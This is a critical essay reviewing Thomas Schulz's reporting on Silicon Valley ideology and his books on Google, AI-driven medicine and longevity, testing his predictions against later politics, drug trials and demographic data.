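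The omission considerably weakens Schulz's argument. He concludes that elected politicians must lead the debate about the future. If the Valley's objection is only that they are slow and make clumsy laws, as Thrun says, the two sides disagree about competence, and a reader might well side with Thrun, who wants to reinvent government but says he wants it "more efficient and more democratic". Thiel's sentence raises the question of whether a majority should decide at all. Schulz attributes to no one by name the view that society must develop new values when its old ones stand in the way. But Thiel, whom he calls the Valley's most prominent libertarian, had made his statement under his own name, in an essay Schulz was already quoting.

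But the sentence would also have damaged Schulz's claim that these men share one worldview, since it puts Thiel and Thrun on opposite sides. Thiel's warning against "technological utopianism" in the same essay also sets them apart. He means the belief that technology has a momentum of its own and guarantees a freer future. Thrun thinks nobody can stop the advance of technology, and Ray Kurzweil has predicted dates for it. Thiel wrote that the future might be much better or much worse, and that one person's effort might decide which.

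### From exit to office

The claim that Thiel wanted nothing to do with Washington was doubtful even in 2015. Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, had taken early money from the CIA's investment arm and sold software to American intelligence agencies. Thiel had also given about $2.6 million in 2012 to a group supporting Ron Paul's presidential campaign. Schulz cites Paul in the first paragraph of his portrait of Thiel as an example of an odd, right-wing libertarian, but does not mention the donation.

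The following year Thiel spoke at the convention that nominated Donald Trump, gave $1.25 million to help elect him and joined his transition team. In 2022 he spent about $15 million supporting the Senate campaign of J. D. Vance, who had worked for one of his investment firms and became vice-president in 2025. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* says Thiel placed his lieutenants throughout the government. One of them, Jim O'Neill, who became deputy health secretary, had sat on the board of the Seasteading Institute, the floating-cities project that Thiel funded.

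Others from Schulz's story also went into government. Gebbia joined Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency, in early 2025, and that August he became the government's first chief design officer, responsible for improving its websites and services. Emil Michael, the Uber executive who had suggested investigating journalists, became an under secretary at the Pentagon. Griffith's *A brief history of Uber's controversies* (2014) opens with Michael's remarks at a private dinner. When Schulz asked Thrun whether the Valley would like to reinvent the state, that prospect seemed distant.

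The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* (2026) reports that technology rose in a decade from fourth to second among the industries that spend the most on lobbying in Washington, mostly because of AI. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent planned to spend $670 billion on AI in 2026, or 2.1 percent of American output. That is slightly more than the share the country spent on railways in the 1850s.

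### One ideology or several

Schulz takes the name for the Valley's worldview, the Californian Ideology, from a 1995 essay by two British media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. The essay described an ideology that combined the hippies' wish to be free of authority with the free-market right's wish to be free of government. Its followers did not have to choose between these freedoms because they expected computers to deliver both. Schulz says the Valley adopted this criticism as the basis for its own ideology, but he gives no evidence. Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, which the essay attacked, rejected the criticism in a furious reply.

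Turner makes the best case for the hippie roots. Between 1965 and 1972 young Americans founded between 2,000 and 6,000 communes, many of them in the hills of northern California. Their members thought that political institutions corrupted everyone who entered them. They hoped that small technologies, from electric guitars to LSD, would bring about a shared state of mind in which nobody needed rules or government. Turner also points to the job market, where engineers changed employers easily and trusted their contacts more than any company, which encouraged individualism even without an ideology behind it.

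Kreye calls it misleading to trace the Valley's ideas to the counterculture. He traces them instead to Henry David Thoreau, the anarcho-capitalism of the economist David Friedman, and Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that Americans were meant to settle the whole continent. This lineage fits Thiel better, and it includes a family tie, since the founder of the Seasteading Institute, Patri Friedman, is David Friedman's son. In the interview with Nguyen, Marx also rejects the countercultural account, arguing that the industry grew out of military spending in the Second World War and the Cold War, always had deep conservative roots, and owed its progressive image largely to friendly journalists.

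Military money explains how the industry could exist, but not what the people in it believed. The New Republic recalls a Stanford laboratory where about twenty long-haired hackers were playing the computer game *Spacewar!* in 1972. The Pentagon's research agency had made the laboratory possible, and Turner and Marx could both have cited it as evidence.

Two slips in the English text make the hippie inheritance look more complete than it is. The caption under Thiel's photograph reads "I wanted to be part of the revolution", but in the article Ապple co-founder Steve Wozniak says this about the counterculture. Thiel's own student rebellion, according to his essay, was a newspaper that opposed the prevailing opinions on campus. The text also oddly lists Noam Chomsky alongside Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. Editors usually write the captions, and an editor or translator may have contributed to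 the list of names too.

Surveys and donation records also suggest that people in the Valley don't share a single ideology. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives in 2017. Most favoured higher taxes on the rich and government health care for those who need it, both of which libertarians oppose, but they were far more hostile to regulation than other Democrats, especially where it protected workers. Schulz was right that they dislike rules but wrong to attribute this to libertarianism. The Ideas Letter cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, in which technology workers were more liberal than those in any other industry except arts and entertainment. Only two other industries had a wider political gap between workers and their bosses, who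 in technology leaned right.

The bosses did not always get along. The magazine Brandknew quotes Thiel, whose fund had invested in Uber's rival Lyft, as once calling Uber "the most ethically challenged company in Silicon Valley". Wired suggests that he differs from his peers mainly in saying openly what they keep to themselves. That may be true of some of them, but the theory is hard to test because it treats their silence as agreement.

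Di Fabio, Dörr and Kowalski (2022), who edited the scholarly volume *Made in California*, think this amounts to a political ideology. In their view, the Valley's companies and leading figures share an understanding of politics, the state and human beings, based on the belief that technology makes a better world. They argue that this puts the companies and their leaders in competition with states over things like money and territory. The volume also cites people who disagree. The economist Nick Srnicek prefers to treat the companies as ordinary capitalist firms rather than as believers or seekers of power. The literary scholar Adrian Daub uses "ideology" in a weaker sense, for the ideas founders use when they need to place their company in world history.

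Srnicek's approach explains Uber well, because a taxi company gains from weak taxi laws regardless of what its founder has read. The approach explains Thiel's essay less well, since the essay brought him years of bad publicity and no obvious profit. Chesky's tweet about Gandhi fits Daub's description very closely.

### Asking for rules

The split became obvious in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed binding rules for the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's position was very different from that of the elite Schulz described.

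David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, Axios reported in December. The charge has some merit, because a large laboratory can afford inspections and paperwork that might put a new competitor out of business. But it fits the other proposals badly, because a ban on a risky training run or a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies first, including Amodei's. In this quarrel a technology executive asked for rules and a government adviser, himself from the Valley, resisted them, which reversed the roles Schulz had assigned.

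AI leaders also disagreed that month about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and Axios stood by its report. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is less clear for a system that decides which benefit claims to pay, because that task is also part of governing.

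## Schulz's books and later cover stories

The first book to follow the cover story appeared in October 2015 and dealt with a single company. Schulz (2015), in *Was Google wirklich will* ("What Google Really Wants"), presented Google as a firm whose leaders firmly believe that technology can improve the world, and who are turning a search engine into a "machine for the future". He then wrote two books on medicine, where his change of tone is easier to see. (*Der Spiegel* has also returned to technology on its cover since 2015, but teams of reporters often write its cover stories, so the subject alone does not show that Schulz had a hand in one.)

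### Inside Google

The publisher advertised the book by citing Schulz's exclusive access to a secretive company. Such access lets a reporter learn things that outsiders can't, but the reporter mostly sees what the company chooses to show and has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Readers on Goodreads, where the book averages about 4.1 out of 5 from some 250 ratings, noticed both the benefit and the drawback. One found it well researched but complained that Schulz's affection for Google shows at the end. Another granted that some people might call it an advertisement, but liked it for countering what this reader considered a hysterical dislike of the company. A Korean reader came away more curious than afraid about a future dominated by AI. These reviewers are ordinary buyers, and people who buy a book about Google may already be fond of the company.

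The projects in the publisher's description have had mixed results. Alphabet, Google's parent company since October 2015, sold its satellite company and its best-known robot maker in 2017 and closed its internet balloon business in 2021. Drones deliver shopping in a few places, and the driverless cars work.

The AI research mattered most. In March 2016 a program from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. So Schulz was right to treat Google as a research company and not just a seller of advertisements. But OpenAI, not Google, turned the transformer into a product for everyone, in 2022. Google had a similar chatbot but held it back, partly out of concern for its reputation. That caution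 conflicts with the cover story's claim that Google thinks the way Uber does.

### Medicine as a computing problem

*Zukunftsmedizin* ("Future Medicine"), first published in 2018, begins at a biotechnology conference in San Francisco. After midnight, in a luxury hotel suite, a researcher starts writing formulas on the wall. When the researcher hesitates, a drug company boss shouts that he will pay for the redecorating. Schulz wants to explain why experts who used to say that biology was too complicated to decipher had become so excited.

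His answer is much the same as Kurzweil's, that biology is turning into information. He writes that Silicon Valley sees the human being mainly as a computational problem. A laboratory reads a patient's genome, sensors on the body or in a phone record heartbeat and blood pressure, and software compares the results with the histories of thousands of other patients. Doctors can then choose a treatment tailored to one person instead of a drug that has to work for as many people as possible, and can often start it before the patient feels ill. The doctor becomes partly a health coach and data manager, and machines soon take over some tasks completely.

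Evidence from radiology supports that last prediction well. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. But Schulz thinks the biggest advance is that AI is helping people "to truly understand our biology", down to the molecular level, as he says in NIM's *AI Will Not Replace the Doctor Patient But it Can Improve it*, an interview for a market research institute in Nuremberg. The obvious example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

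Medicine is still a long way from turning an understanding of proteins into cures, and Schulz's account of how fast it will get there is weaker. Instead of Kurzweil's thirty steps, he uses grains of rice that double with each square of a chessboard. He places the past 10,000 years of human progress on the first half of the board and reports that many scientists think the second half began around 2010. But if 32 squares took 10,000 years, each took about 310 years on average, and at that pace the next doubling is due around 2320. To get doublings every few years, he would have to start the board much later, with the computer, and then it would no longer describe the progress of humanity.

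Drug development moved in the opposite direction for decades. The analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's name backwards. The decline stopped around 2010. Computers improved enormously over those sixty years while each new drug became more expensive to find, so better computing alone evidently wasn't enough to make drugs cheaper to find. The AI of 2026 may be, because it can help with the reasoning as well as the calculation, but it can't shorten the years it takes to find out in a trial whether patients live longer.

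### From restraint to keeping up

In 2015, Der Spiegel asked of Silicon Valley's elite, "Do they need to be reined in?" above the English version of Schulz's cover story. That year, Schulz reported Sebastian Thrun's view that nobody can stop progress. Three years later, Schulz wrote the same thing as his own view and added "and that is a good thing", arguing from history that humanity does better with every decade.

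He also writes that the hopes for medicine clearly outweigh the warnings about misused data and overpowering machines, if only because computerisation has always made everything cheaper. It hasn't made medicine cheaper. American hospitals and doctors moved to electronic records in the decade after 2009, with tens of billions of dollars in public money, and the country's health costs kept rising. Schulz is also wrong that health spending is the largest part of national product in most countries. It averages about 9 percent in rich countries and is around 17 percent in the United States.

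Some of the new warmth comes from the subject, since hardly anyone would oppose a cure for cancer as a taxi driver might oppose Uber. Schulz still has worries, and asks whether health will become a status symbol, whether patients will have to give up their data to get it, and who may decide about changes to embryos that later generations inherit. Peter Dabrock, then chairman of the German Ethics Council, tells him he is surprised that the debate is not more intense. The worry about embryos was timely, as in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Schulz also fears that the winners will be an educated elite, a few wealthy people or "a handful of US corporations", which repeats the cover story's complaint.

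His demands on politicians have changed, though. In the cover story, he asked them for guidelines that would limit the companies. The last chapter of *Zukunftsmedizin* is about why Germany is unprepared for the health revolution and what it should do now. In slides for a 2019 talk, Schulz compared American venture capital with Europe's and listed sums next to the Valley's medical projects: a billion dollars for a blood test that finds cancer early, 600 million for a universal test for infections, and 500 million for printed organs. The slides suggest he was mostly worried about Europe falling behind.

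He became calmer about the companies as well. In 2018 he called a chapter "Attack of the Tech Giants". After the Covid vaccines had appeared, the insurer Swiss Life asked him in an interview, *The conservative estimate*, whether the big technology firms would shape medicine more than drug companies or doctors. He answered, "No, not directly." He thought Google was unlikely to start selling medicines. He expected it and the others to supply the computing, first AI and then quantum computers, which he thought would become viable in four to six years. This is plausible as a business forecast, although Alphabet has owned a company that designs drugs, Isomorphic Labs, since 2021. It is less reassuring about power, because if only a few firms can afford the machines, hospitals and drug makers will depend on their prices and conditions.

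### A vaccine, Alzheimer's disease and a blood test

Schulz's best prediction was about Moderna. In 2018 he described how the company sends molecules into cells as instructions, so that the body makes its own medicine, an idea he says every doctor would have called mad a few years before. Moderna had no products on the market then, but by the end of 2020 its Covid vaccine was in use and the method had worked on a very large scale. The success fits less well with the book's account of where such advances would come from, since Moderna is in Massachusetts and its main competitor, BioNTech, is in Mainz, Germany, a country Schulz considered unprepared.

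Schulz's opening example was Denali, a start-up near San Francisco that set out to defeat Alzheimer's and similar diseases. It raised about $220 million within days in January 2015, and Schulz reports that it took 390 days to reach a value of a billion dollars, six fewer than Facebook. (The Facebook figure can't be right, since investors valued that company at only about $100 million when it was 15 months old.) Denali's valuation reflected what investors hoped for, but its most advanced drug turned out to be for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The first drugs shown to slow Alzheimer's came from established companies following a theory from the early 1990s. One of these drugs, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over 18 months in a trial of about 1,800 people. That was a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which many families would not notice.

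Schulz relied heavily on Denali's co-founder Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then president of Stanford University, who told him that research on disease had entered a golden age. Tessier-Lavigne resigned the presidency in 2023 after a panel found manipulated data in papers from laboratories he ran. The panel concluded that he had not falsified anything himself but had failed to correct the record. This doesn't refute what he said about the field, but it shows the weakness of relying on eminent people's confidence. Early in the book, Schulz supports the claim of a revolution with five short quotations, from the heads of the American drug regulator, a cancer institute, the drug company Roche and Microsoft's research division, and from a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool Crispr. Nearly all of them had money, budgets or reputations at stake.

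The cancer blood test has been examined most rigorously. Grail, the best-funded company in the field, raised well over a billion dollars for a test that looks for fragments of tumour DNA. In an early study it detected 90 percent of cancers that had spread widely but only 17 percent of those at the first stage, when treatment helps most. The English health service then tried it on more than 140,000 people. In February 2026 Grail reported that the trial had missed its main goal, a clear reduction in cancers found at the two latest stages, although fewer were found at the last stage. The test may still prove useful, but early detection has been harder than it seemed it would be.

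Schulz allowed for such results. He wrote that not everything would work, that the book was not about exactly which technologies would succeed, and that the future he described might take 15 years instead of five and look quite different. Those conditions make his forecast almost impossible to prove wrong before 2033. His publisher, however, promised that many dreams, including curing Alzheimer's and living decades longer, would come true "in the next few years".

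### Living to 100

*Zukunftsmedizin* had one chapter on longevity, which reported that most experts expected life expectancy to rise considerably, perhaps to 120, and that some people in the Valley hoped for 200 or even 500. Schulz (2024) devotes a whole book to the subject, *Projekt Lebensverlängerung* ("Project Life Extension"). Its subtitle refers to 100 healthy years and "what we must do ourselves". In 2018 he had insisted that he was not writing a health guide. For the 2024 book, according to Premium Medical Circle's *Project Life Extension*, he interviewed nutrition experts as well as cancer researchers and AI specialists, in roughly 150 interviews overall. He also told the podcast what he had changed in his own habits. In 2015 Schulz wanted politicians to act, and he now wants his readers to act as well.

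According to Swiss Life's headline, Schulz considers it a conservative estimate that people born today will live to 100. Swiss Life sells pensions, so it has a commercial interest in the figure. Whether the estimate is conservative depends on how fast life expectancy rises. Germany's published life expectancy, about 81 years, assumes that today's death rates never change. If it instead rises by *r* years every year, and a child born now lives to exactly the life expectancy of the year in which he or she dies, the age at death *x* is 81 + *rx*, which gives *x* = 81/(1 − *r*). At the old pace of 2.5 years per decade, *r* is 0.25 and the child reaches 108, which would make Schulz's estimate cautious. But in the 2010s German life expectancy rose by less than one year, and at one year per decade the child reaches only 90. For the average to reach 100, life expectancy would have to rise by 1.9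 years per decade for a century.

Demographers have become less optimistic about how long people will live. In 2009 Kaare Christensen and colleagues thought most babies born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100 if gains in life expectancy continued. In October 2024, the month after Schulz's book came out, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that these gains had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations. They thought it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live to 100 on average. Only one person is reliably known to have lived past 120, Jeanne Calment of France, who died at 122.

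Ending all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most people who die of cancer are old and would soon die of something else. To gain the 20 or 30 years that Schulz mentions in 2018, medicine would have to slow ageing as a whole rather than defeat diseases one at a time. The demographers' forecasts extend past trends, so they don't account for a drug that could do this, and AI makes such a drug more likely than it was when he began writing about the subject. His estimate could still come true, but it isn't "conservative", because it depends on a breakthrough that has not yet happened.

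Schulz now also has a role in the field he reports on. He joined the advisory board of a centre for healthy longevity at Toulouse University Hospital in 2024, the year the book appeared, according to *Thomas Schulz*, Life Summit's speaker biography of him.

Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist and another former head of the German Ethics Council, thinks the whole discussion focuses on the wrong things. In DocCheck's *Longevity zwischen Wissenschaft und Wahn*, she says that social and economic conditions, such as work and housing, matter far more in total for how long people live. German figures offer considerable support for her view. Researchers at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, found in 2019 that men in the lowest income group died 8.6 years earlier on average than men in the highest, and women 4.4 years earlier. Income doesn't explain all of the gap, because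 illness also makes people poor, but the gap for men is nearly three times what a complete cure for cancer would add to life expectancy.
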